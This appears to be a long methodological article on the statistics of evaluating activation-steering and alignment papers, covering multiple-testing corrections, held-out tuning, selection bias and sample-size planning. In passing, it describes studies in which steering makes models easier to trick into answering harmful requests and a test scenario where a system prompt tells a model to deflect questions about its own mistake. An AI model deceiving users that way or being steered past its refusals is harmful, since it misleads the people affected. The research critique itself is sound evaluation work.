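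One of their examples is a study in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents. The standard error of that difference was 3.3 points, similar to that of a paired comparison on 100 items. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well below one point. Even if the true difference were one point, statistically significant estimates would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

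This calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated a median power of 13% for a collection of clinical trials, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. Card and colleagues found that in language research the ratio also grows when two models agree on fewer items. If two vectors have the same true effect, the one that changes fewer answers should therefore produce less exaggeration.

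Tuning in steps repeats the selection at every step. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a rule that keeps any change that raises the measured score. If a change lowers the true score by four points and the measurement has a standard error of four points, the rule will still keep the change 16% of the time. When it does, the change will look like an improvement of about two points on average.

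### Correcting a table of p-values

Suppose a team tests one steering vector on eight behaviours and gets the p-values below. Six are under 0.05.

| Behaviour | p-value | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.008 | 0.0063 |
| Sycophancy | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.049 | 0.0125 |
| Harmful requests | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.072 | 0.0188 |
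| Toxicity | 0.027 | 0.0100 | 0.135 | 0.0250 |
| Privacy | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.135 | 0.0313 |
| Social bias | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.135 | 0.0375 |
| Power-seeking | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.400 | 0.0438 |
| Overconfidence | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.600 | 0.0500 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, compares every p-value with 0.05 / 8 and leaves only hallucination significant. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at harmful requests, so two results are significant. Holm's method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

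The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i / 8, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Privacy has the largest p-value within its threshold, so five results are significant. They include toxicity, whose p-value is above its own threshold but smaller than privacy's.

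Some papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. With eight tests, Holm's method multiplies the smallest raw p-value by 8, the next by 7 and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. This is why toxicity, privacy and social bias share an adjusted p-value of 0.135. For the same reason, Chandrahas got an adjusted p-value of 0.065 for three MMLU gaps of different sizes.

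Holm's method suits a team that will make a definite claim about each significant behaviour, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits one that is screening behaviours for further testing and can tolerate a few false leads. The difference in power may be modest. In a simulation of 20 outcomes with three real effects, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found that Holm's method detected an average of 1.3 of the three and Benjamini-Hochberg detected 1.5.

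Benjamini-Hochberg also assumes the tests are independent or positively dependent. This assumption could fail if an unusually strong vector raises one score and lowers another. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or 2.72, which would leave only hallucination significant.

The correction must count every test the team ran, including unreported ones. For a search over 20 settings, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With 15 discordant items out of 100, the best setting would need at least 14 gains and at most 1 loss to pass, a difference of 13 percentage points. The correction changes only whether the result is significant, so the estimated gain remains inflated.

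These methods protect against false alarms, but a capability check needs protection against missed losses. Applying Holm's method to tests for a loss on each of eight benchmarks makes each loss harder to detect. A team that claims no harm on any of the eight should instead pass an equivalence test on every one. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the team can't make the claim if any one of them fails.

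### Pulling estimates towards their average

A hierarchical model corrects the estimates themselves. It assumes the true effects on the eight behaviours vary around a common average, and estimates both the average and the variation from the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this "partial pooling" as a compromise between analysing every group separately and treating all groups as identical.

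Suppose the eight measured gains average 2 points and have a variance of 24 squared points. If each test has 100 items and 15% are discordant, chance error accounts for about 15 of the 24. The remaining 9 is the estimated variance of the true effects. The model therefore keeps 9/24, or 37.5%, of each estimate's distance from the average. A measured gain of 10 points becomes an estimate of 2 + 0.375 × 8 = 5 points.

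If the model's assumptions hold, this also corrects for selecting the largest gain. But eight estimates are too few to measure well how much the true effects vary. In this example, their standard deviation could plausibly be anything from zero to nine points. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated prior can leave the exaggeration in place or increase it. One way to check is to fit the model with and without pooling, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did for five laboratory tasks before choosing a pooled version by cross-validation.

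Pooling can also hide a serious side effect. If steering's true effect on one score were a ten-point loss while the average gain was two points, the pooled estimate would be a loss of only 2.5 points. A safety study should therefore publish the unpooled estimates too.

### Choosing on some items and reporting on others

A more direct remedy is to choose the setting on one group of items and report its score on another. Chance errors in the second group then can't influence the choice, so the reported gain is unbiased no matter how many settings the team tried.

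*LocUS* (2026) chose its steering strength on one half of MMLU's 14,042 items and reported results on the other. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) used 30 separately written examples to choose its settings. So few examples may lead to a poor choice, but they can't inflate the benchmark results.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) used 20% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, to choose between candidate directions, and reported confidence intervals from the other 80%. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the vectors with clear and consistent effects, then applied the same filter to randomly chosen vectors. The filter alone explained part of the improvement, which readers could not have learned from the main results.

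Splitting a set of only 100 items greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose one of 20 settings raises the true score by five points, the others have no effect, and any two settings produce different results on about 15% of items.

| | Choose and report on the same 100 items | Choose on 50, report on the other 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the good setting | 50% | 31% |
| Reported gain | too high on average | unbiased |
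| 95% interval around a five-point gain | 7.5 points either way, before allowing for selection | 10.6 points either way |

Even if the team chose the good setting, the exact McNemar test on 50 items would detect its five-point effect only about 7% of the time, compared with about 20% for 100 items and a setting fixed in advance.

The team can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, so that every item counts toward the reported score. However, selecting on each half may produce different settings, so the average describes the selection procedure instead of one particular vector.

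Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeated such splits ten times while tuning prompts for 11 models on MMLU-Pro. They report that choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same items gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. However, the reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so part of that gap is the best prompt's real advantage over a typical one. The gap was only 0.7 to 0.9 points when the comparison was with repeated splits that also picked a single winner, and this is a better estimate of the inflation from reusing items.

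With a public benchmark, the team can often choose a setting on some of the items and report on the rest, instead of splitting its short test. For example, choosing on 100 of TruthfulQA's items and reporting on the other 717 would give an interval of ±2.8 points. Questions that share a passage or template should stay in the same group.

### Five seeds for a configuration already chosen

*Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval that readers could easily take to cover more than it does. The method finds clusters in a model's activations on harmful prompts and builds a steering vector from the clusters with no close counterpart among harmless prompts. The main measure, Δρ, is how much better this vector separates harmful from harmless prompts than the usual vector, which is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

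They built the vectors from training prompts and measured Δρ on held-out prompts, so no vector was scored on the prompts that produced it. But they also used the held-out scores to search for the best configuration:

1. They ran a baseline version with 20 seeds and used the results to set a minimum gain.
2. They tried a large batch of random configurations, varying the layer and the clustering settings, and kept those with the highest Δρ.
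3. They tried variations on these and ranked them by Δρ again.
4. They reran the leading candidates with new seeds and dropped any whose average gain was below the minimum.
5. They chose the winner by how much it increased the share of answers to harmful prompts that two automated judges marked as unsafe.

For the winning configuration, the five seeds in step 4 gave an average Δρ of 0.0092 (interval 0.0065 to 0.0119). The interval reflects noise between runs, because only the seed changed. Using new seeds also removed some of the luck from the earlier steps, which is a strength of the design.

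The interval does not cover data noise, because all five runs used the same split of the prompts. A configuration that happened to suit the held-out prompts could do well with every seed. The interval also omits variation from the search, which might have chosen a different configuration on other prompts. The paper describes no additional set of prompts reserved for the final results. Its results table lists a "best" Δρ of 0.0127, the highest of the five seeds and 38% above their average.

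The separation score also left little room for improvement. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it can't exceed about 2, and the usual vector already scored about 1.97 on the same model in a separate comparison.

The results on the model's behaviour have no confidence interval. Out of 104 harmful prompts, the number of answers marked unsafe rose from 53 to 72 according to Llama Guard 3 and from 1 to 3 according to HarmBench's classifier. Guérand and Nguyen chose the best configuration by these same increases, so both are probably somewhat inflated. Selection could easily explain the rise from 1 to 3, but probably not the rise from 53 to 72. The disagreement between the two classifiers is a larger source of uncertainty than selection.

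They also tested six models, reported the best of 13 layers for each, and interpreted the six positive values of Δρ as evidence that the method works across model families. But if the new vector were no better than the usual one, and each layer's Δρ were equally likely to be positive or negative, the best of 13 independent layers would still be positive 99.99% of the time. Results at different layers are not independent, but a positive maximum is still weak evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum was only 0.001, less than half the standard deviation between seeds for the winning configuration. The maximum for Gemma-2-9B, 0.75, is much harder to attribute to luck.

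Repeating the whole search on several random splits of the prompts would have accounted for both noise in the data and the effect of selecting the best configuration. By the paper's estimate, the full search took 3.3 hours on one GPU, so five repetitions would have taken less than a day.

### One short test used in many papers

When many teams use the same public short test, their studies together amount to one large search. The 100 TruthfulQA items that Maia Polo and colleagues released have the same chance errors for everyone who uses them. Under the earlier assumptions, the best of 1,000 useless methods would appear to gain about 9 points on those items, compared with 0.9 points on a test of 10,000 items. This apparent gain is in addition to any effect of luck in choosing the items during calibration.

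Evidence from older benchmarks is fairly reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new test sets for heavily used benchmarks. Scores fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. A review of many machine learning competitions also found little sign of substantial overfitting. However, many of these tests had far more than a hundred items. CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, has 10,000 test images.

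Alignment papers also tend to report several measures at once, such as truthfulness, refusals and general capability. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that this can weaken the protection. The test size needed to track the best results reliably grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of measures is fixed, but it can grow with the square root when there are enough measures. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. This is a worst-case result, so the effect may be much smaller in ordinary research.

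Replications are also less informative when teams share a short test. If ten teams find that similar vectors raise the score on the same hundred items, their agreement provides evidence about run noise but very little about data noise. Each team could instead draw its own random hundred from the full benchmark and publish the list, so later teams could test the method on different questions.

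## Sample sizes, error bars and effect sizes in steering and alignment papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The rate may differ for papers that test alignment methods, but Card and colleagues found similar omissions in older language research, and Singh audited 16 compression claims and found none with a margin stated in advance. When a paper gives no error bar, readers can often estimate a rough one from the number of items.

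The seven papers compared below include one influential early paper, recent papers with very different sample sizes, and a large comparison of methods. Several make claims about side effects that readers can check against the papers' own tables. Because the papers are not a random sample, they illustrate possible problems but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) popularized a simple way to build a steering vector, which is to average the differences in activations between pairs of prompts that are identical except for the final answer. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which predates the similarly titled paper discussed above, applied this method to 36 datasets and looked at its effect on individual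 questions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how steering changes a model's resistance to harmful requests, and included a capability check. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network that edits activations to fit a written instruction such as "Be helpful". *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) is a preregistered study of whether steering reduces capability more in compressed models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures. The seventh paper is *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*.

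The table gives two thresholds for each test. The first is the minimum detectable effect, assuming 15% discordant items as before. The second is 196/√n points, and any difference above it is significant no matter how many answers changed. This is because no item in a paired comparison can change by more than the full range of the score, so the standard error can't exceed 100/√n points. Both thresholds treat the items as independent and leave out run noise, judge errors and the effect of picking the best setting.

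| Paper and test | Items | Repeats | Error bars or test | Reported change (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Always significant above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, behaviours | 50 per behaviour | One vector | None | Up to 45 | 14 | 28 |
| Panickssery and colleagues, MMLU | 570, ten random items per subject | One vector per behaviour | None | −6 to +2 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
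| Braun and colleagues | 500 in each of 36 datasets | Seven types of prompt | Spread across items | A third of items moved the wrong way | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Li and colleagues, MMLU | 14,042 if complete | One run | None | −8.5 to +12.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Shi and colleagues, personality traits | 20 for each of 3 traits | Ten answers per item | None | +53 to +77 | 7 | 25 |
| Shi and colleagues, TruthfulQA | All 817 | One answer per item | None | +4 to +17 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
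| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation*, honesty | 112 scenarios | One seed | Error bars on each score | +53 | 10 | 19 |
| Bhandari and Wade, GSM8K | 200 per run | Five runs with fresh samples | 90% intervals and an equivalence test | −8 to +1 | 5 to 12 | Not applicable |
| Yang and colleagues, concept expression | 50 concepts in the language tests | Several training subsets | Spread across training subsets | +1.3 on a scale from 0 to 2 | 0.4 standard deviations | 0.55 on the same scale |

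Some of the minimum detectable effects depend on other assumptions. The personality trait figure assumes that effects vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the honesty figure assumes that the paper's "±" values are standard errors. The GSM8K range is based on the width of the published intervals.

### Large effects that survive a small test

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* tested honesty by giving a model a role and a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The system prompt told the model to deflect when the affected user asked about it. A judge model gave the unsteered answers an average honesty score of 24 out of 100, compared with 77 for answers under the best setting of one steering method.

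That setting came from a sweep over 80 layers and seven strengths, apparently scored on the same 112 scenarios. If all 560 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the highest score would add about 8 points by luck. Subtracting those leaves at least 45 of the 53 points, far more than the 19 needed for significance whatever the pattern of answers.

The paper then applied the chosen setting to MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. This result is especially convincing because the researchers had chosen the setting before testing on MASK. Even on a hundred items, a difference that large would exceed four standard errors.

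Shi and colleagues also report large changes from few questions. To test control, they steered models towards being evil, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) or prone to hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average trait score rose from 5 to 82 out of 100. Sampling ten answers to each of the 20 questions per trait reduces the prediction noise, but not the noise from using so few questions. The 60 questions are enough to detect a 77-point change, but too few to show that UniSteer beats contrastive activation addition on that model (81.75 against 80.67).

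The scoring rule also makes that comparison harder to interpret. It averages the trait score only over answers with a coherence score above 40 out of 100, so a method that produces many incoherent answers is not penalized for them, and the averages for two methods may cover different questions.

Panickssery and colleagues tested each behaviour on just 50 questions and used the same questions to choose which layer to steer. Their largest effects are still well beyond chance. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the vector for coordinating with other AIs raised the average probability of the matching answer from 30% to 75%. A lucky choice of layer is also unlikely to explain the results, since the effects of all seven vectors peaked at similar layers.

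Smaller effects in the same data are unclear. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered measured sycophancy from 69% to 62% in the smaller model and from 63% to 60% in the larger one. With 50 questions, drops of seven and three points could easily be noise. Subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy further, to 54% and 56%. Sycophancy was therefore higher with the vector added than with it subtracted, so the vector may work as intended over the whole range.

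### Small gains on TruthfulQA and written constraints

On TruthfulQA, Shi and colleagues used all 817 questions, with one answer to each. UniSteer raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 54.4 to 71.4, a 17-point gain that is larger than any reasonable error bar. The gains on the other two models were 4.1 and 4.9 points, close to the minimum detectable effect of 3.8 points.

The researchers tuned the strength of the edit separately for each model and benchmark, trying three to five values on TruthfulQA. They mention a validation split for tuning three of the competing methods but not for tuning UniSteer. If they chose the strength using the test questions, picking the best of five values would raise the score by about one point through luck. The 4.9-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B is probably too large for this to explain. The 3.1-point lead over the best competing method on that model is much less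 certain, because it is only about two standard errors if the two methods' errors are independent.

The paper also defines the TruthfulQA score in two ways, as the product of a truthfulness score and an informativeness score, and as the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. The published values fit the first definition, because no whole number of answers out of 817 gives 63.95% or 85.91%, the scores of two unsteered models. Error bars that treat each answer as pass or fail are therefore only approximate here.

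RECAST is a benchmark that checks whether a response obeys every one of up to five or ten written constraints. The percentage scores of UniSteer and the unsteered models correspond to whole numbers out of 498 prompts. Converted to counts, UniSteer's gains across three models and two versions of the test are 0, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 13 prompts. A gain of six is significant only if steering caused no previously passing response to fail. A gain of 13 can be significant with up to about a dozen such failures.

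For the model and test with zero gain, Shi and colleagues write that scores stayed below or close to the unsteered score at every strength they tried. The results table shows an exact tie, so the published figure is probably the best of six strengths. The other five comparisons had similar sweeps, so their small gains may also be partly due to chance, from picking the best score in each sweep.

Panickssery and colleagues are more cautious about a TruthfulQA result. They expected subtracting the sycophancy vector to make a model more truthful, and in the larger Llama 2 the score rose from 0.60 to 0.62. They call the effect small and ask for more investigation. Of the 32 categories they report, 19 improved, 8 got worse and 5 stayed the same to two decimals. By a rough test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time if improvements and declines were equally likely (p = 0.052).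 This is weak evidence for a real effect, and it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter.

### "No harm" on MMLU

The MMLU check by Panickssery and colleagues became a template for later steering papers. They drew ten random questions from each of the 57 subjects, reduced each question to two answer choices, and measured the average probability of the correct one. The unsteered score was 0.63. Adding and subtracting each of seven vectors gave 14 steered scores, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They conclude that, "with some variation", steering "does not significantly affect MMLU performance", but they give no significance test or confidence interval.

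A six-point loss on 570 questions is probably significant. Assuming all settings used the same questions, even after a Bonferroni correction for 14 comparisons and an allowance for rounding, the loss could be due to chance only if the probability of the correct answer typically changed by more than 40 points per question, which is implausible for a vector that shifted the average by six.

Guessing between two answers gives a score of 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 13 points above chance, and the worst setting removed almost half of that margin. That setting subtracted the hallucination vector, as a developer would do to make the model more reliable. Subtracting the vectors for sycophancy, survival instinct, short-sightedness and coordination with other AIs lowered the score by 5, 4, 2 and 2 points, respectively. Adding the corrigibility vector, which makes a model more willing to accept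 correction, raised it by one point. Most of the settings that a developer would choose for safety therefore lowered the score, although the two-point losses could be noise.

Li and colleagues ran a capability check because they had found that steering can make models much easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and they wanted to rule out general damage as the cause. They tested three vectors, each added and subtracted at a strength of 1.5, on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged" and the largest changes as typically below 5%. The table below gives the unsteered accuracy and the range across the six steered settings.

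| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5% to 67.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 33.7% | 32.6% to 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1% to 56.0% | 47.0% | 43.3% to 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9% to 58.4% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0% to 78.4% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1% to 81.4% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

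Llama 2 lost accuracy on MMLU in every setting, by 6 points on average and 8.5 at worst. On the full benchmark, any difference above 1.7 points is significant. Even with 500 questions, an 8.5-point loss would be significant unless nearly every answer had changed. "Typically below 5%" is true of most columns in the paper's table, but it does not reflect the clear loss in this one of the six models. General damage could still be part of the explanation for Llama 2.

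Three other patterns suggest problems with the test. Gemma scored exactly 22.0% in every setting, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model at that level has no measurable ability to lose, so its constant score is not evidence that steering was harmless. Qwen2.5 7B scored 20 points lower than the smaller 3B model, and steering raised its score by as much as 12.3 points. The scoring may have misread many of its answers, in which case steering could have changed their format rather than the model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, all four Qwen models kept exactly the same score in all 24 steered runs, which would be very unlikely if the vector had been changing their answers.

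A more precise error bar would not fix these problems. Bhandari and Wade found a similar fault in their own study before it affected their conclusions. They first applied the vector only at the last position in the text and had the model answer each MMLU question in a single step, and accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they applied the vector at all positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They concluded that the original test couldn't detect the damage and switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and steering acts on every step.

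In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation*, the 16-point MMLU loss described earlier came from one of the paper's two selective methods, which change only some activations. Uniform steering lost about 13 points in the same setting (honesty on Llama), although the abstract says that the selective methods preserve capabilities better.

That same method and setting produced the 81.2% on MASK. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players, using them to steer the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. The paper attributes this to honesty, on the grounds that the selective methods cause no measurable capability loss. But MMLU fell by 16 points, so the impostors may also have played worse. The second selective method lost only about three points on MMLU and raised the win rate to 80%, so it gives better evidence of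 the effect of honesty alone.

Larger tests can detect much smaller effects. MetaSteer's check on the full MMLU and the LocUS check on half of it have minimum detectable effects of 0.9 and 1.3 points, respectively. The minimum for the tinyBenchmarks tests in *Angular Steering* is about 10 points if each set of 100 items is treated as a random sample, so those tests can rule out a large drop in score but not a moderate one.

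### A preregistered study with inconclusive results

Bhandari and Wade did most of what is recommended in the earlier sections, but most of their results were still inconclusive. They set a three-point margin and a decision rule in advance, repeated each experiment five times with new examples and new test questions, and listed every departure from the plan.

One study tested whether steering reduces capability more in a compressed model than in the original. For each version of a model, the researchers found the steering strength that produced a comparable change in sentiment, then measured how far accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions fell at that strength. They then compared the two versions by subtracting the fall in the original from the fall in the compressed model. This difference combines four accuracy scores, each with its own error, so it is noisier than a comparison of two scores.

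| Model | 8-bit compression: extra cost of steering (90% interval, points) | 4-bit compression: extra cost of steering (90% interval, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

The narrowest interval for a single model extends about 2.8 points each way, so it could fit within the three-point margin only if its centre were almost exactly zero. The researchers' power analysis had already put the chance of showing equivalence in a single model near zero, so they planned to combine 12 comparisons, covering four models and three behaviours. They report three of the 12 and describe the combined results as provisional.

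Only the combined interval for 8-bit compression falls within the margin, and that result depends on how the interval is calculated. The published interval matches a multiplier of 1.645, which assumes the variation between models is well known. With only three models, Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.92, which widens the interval to −3.9 to 2.0. The wider interval extends past the margin, but only on the side where steering loses fewer points after compression. The study therefore still supports the more useful claim that 8-bit compression adds no more than three points to the loss from steering sentiment in these models.

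Some effects in the data are large and clear. Before any steering, 4-bit compression lowered Mistral's accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the drop was almost the same in a separate set of runs. The compressed model therefore had less accuracy to lose, which helps explain why steering appeared to reduce accuracy less after compression.

In another experiment, the researchers steered models towards shorter reasoning and measured its length on only about ten prompts per steering strength. Reasoning became 12% to 30% shorter, depending on the model. At slightly higher strengths the models stopped producing any text, which ten prompts are plenty to detect.

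Marking errors can also matter as much as sample size. After data collection had begun, the researchers found that their marking program missed some correct final answers. Fixing it changed the marks of 1,644 answers and reversed an earlier decision to exclude one run. They could re-mark the answers because they had saved them all.

### When a third of the questions move the wrong way

Steering can produce an average gain and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some questions. Braun and colleagues measured this on 36 datasets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, such as whether it would accept being corrected. For each question, they measured the gap between the scores the model gives the two answers just before choosing one, and checked whether steering moved that gap in the intended direction.

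Every type of steering vector tested worked on average, but steering moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% in some datasets to 50% in others. Answer sampling can't explain these reversals, because the scores come from a single calculation with no random choice. But many of the reversals would not change the model's answer, so the result does not mean that a third of the answers got worse.

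Reversals shrink the average. If steering moved two-thirds of questions by one unit in the right direction and the rest by one unit in the wrong direction, the average effect would be only a third of a unit. They also make the average harder to measure. Here are three ways to gain five points on a pass-or-fail test, with the number of items needed for 80% power:

| Gains per 100 items | Losses per 100 items | Items needed |
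|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 149 |
| 10 | 5 | 463 |
| 20 | 15 | 1,091 |

The middle row is the steering example used throughout, in which a third of the changed answers moved the wrong way. All three cases have the same average gain, but they would affect someone using the model very differently, and in the last row steering makes 15 out of every 100 answers worse.

An average that includes many reversals also depends heavily on the mix of questions. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector, TruthfulQA scores rose by 11 points on questions about misinformation and fell by 6 on questions about religion. Most categories have at most a few dozen questions, so much of this variation may be noise. If it were real, a benchmark with more questions about religion could show a loss.

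Researchers build a steering vector by averaging the differences between many pairs of activations. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals in datasets where these differences pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before they run any benchmark to predict where steering is likely to be unreliable.

In the same study, vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, but those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The run noise from using only one vector is therefore a minor weakness in the work of Panickssery and colleagues, who had 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour. It is a bigger concern for the honesty vector in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation*, which came from 50 training scenarios. More examples from the same dataset don't help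 if the dataset represents the behaviour poorly.

### Comparing 23 methods on 15 measures

A paper that checks only MMLU can miss damage to other behavior. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, an evaluation suite that covers fluency, mathematics, instruction following, bias, resistance to harmful requests and other side effects. They tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, mostly by steering responses to express one of 500 concepts. The more resource-intensive tests used 50 concepts.

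Their main finding is that no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing larger side effects overall. The gap is substantial in the smaller model. On scales from 0 to 2, prompting raised concept expression by 0.96 and lowered the relevance of responses by 0.11. A-PSR, one of the most effective steering methods, raised expression by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. Fifty concepts are enough to detect both differences between prompting and A-PSR unless those differences varied enormously from one concept to the next.

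The researchers chose each method's strength using the full set of evaluation prompts, and they acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small because there are so many concepts. This bias would tend to favour methods with an adjustable strength over prompting, so it can't explain why steering did not beat prompting.

The combined measure of side effects is harder to interpret. It averages eleven measures after putting them on a common scale. A-PSR scored 0.12 in the larger model, but a method that fell by the entire range on one measure and didn't change on the other ten would score 0.09. A low average therefore doesn't guarantee that every side effect is small, and the paper notes that the ranking of methods changes from one side effect to another.

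Yang and colleagues also tested whether results carry over from English to four other languages. They report that the loss of relevance was larger in the other languages for 11 of 13 methods, and the loss of fluency for 9 of 13. If the methods were independent and increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur 27% of the time. The count is even weaker evidence because the methods answered the same prompts. The sizes of the changes are more informative, since the count treats large and small increases alike. The fluency loss for DiffMean, a method close to contrastive activation addition, grew from 0.26 to 0.58, while for prompting it barely changed, from 0.014 to 0.016.

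## Designing a short evaluation that can support its claim

A short calculation before the first run would have predicted many of the inconclusive results in these papers. Suppose a team can collect at most 2,000 responses. It wants to show that steering raises truthfulness, with an expected gain of five points, and lowers capability by no more than two points.

### Spending 2,000 responses

The team measures truthfulness with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. This form needs no judge, and a model can't raise its score by refusing to answer, but it measures which answers the model picks rather than what it writes. The steered and unsteered versions answer the same items. Each version answers each item only once, because TruthfulQA has more questions than the team's budget covers, and a new item is at least as useful as a repeated one.

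If 15% of items are discordant, then by the earlier formula, detecting a five-point gain with 80% power takes 463 items. The exact McNemar test requires a few dozen more, so the team draws 500 at random.

The evaluation also needs separate items for choosing a layer and strength. It draws another 40 TruthfulQA questions and runs them once with each of four candidate settings, once with the unsteered model, and once with the steering code at strength zero. The last two runs should differ only by ordinary answer noise, so a large gap would suggest a software fault.

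This leaves 760 responses for capability, enough for both versions to answer 380 random MMLU questions.

| Part | Items | Responses | Test (5% level) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the setting | 40 | 240 | None | Not applicable |
| Truthfulness | 500 | 1,000 | Exact McNemar, two-sided | 80% if the true gain is five points |
| Capability | 380 | 760 | Non-inferiority, two-point margin | 26% if the true loss is zero |

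The budget can support the truthfulness claim but not the capability claim. With 380 items, the difference in MMLU scores has a standard error of 2.0 points, as large as the margin. A full equivalence test could not succeed with that many items, because its 90% interval would extend 3.3 points either way. Using all 2,000 responses on MMLU would raise the power for the capability claim only to about 50%. Even if steering works exactly as the team hopes, the evaluation has about a 21% chance of establishing both claims.

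The team could support the two-point claim by testing 2,320 MMLU items instead of 380, but the study would then need 5,880 responses. It could also keep the 380 items and make a weaker claim, since they give 80% power for a margin of about five points. If the two versions tied on those items, the team could rule out a loss of more than 3.3 points.

All of these figures assume 15% discordance. The 40 tuning items are too few to confirm that rate, since six discordant items out of 40 are compatible with a true share from 7% to 29%. At 30%, the power of the truthfulness test would fall to about 50%, and restoring it would take 934 items, more than TruthfulQA contains. Power also depends on the size of the effect. If steering really adds three points, the test has only about a 40% chance of detecting it, even at 15% discordance.

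The choice of seeds determines which vectors the truthfulness claim covers. The team can build five vectors from different random samples of examples and use each to steer responses to a random fifth of the test items, which requires no extra responses. The McNemar test then applies to the average effect of those five vectors. To make a claim about new vectors built the same way, the team would apply a t-test to the five average gains. That test has only about 60% power, even if all five vectors are equally good. Using several hundred examples per vector should at least keep the variation between them small.

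### Correcting cheap predictions with a random sample

Some teams can get more precision from the same number of responses by using predictions. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines cheap predictions for every item with real results for a random sample. Suppose an IRT model fitted to other models' answers predicts how a new model will do on TruthfulQA:

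1. The predicted pass rate, averaged over all 817 items, is 58%.
2. The team draws 100 items at random and runs the model on them. It passes 65.
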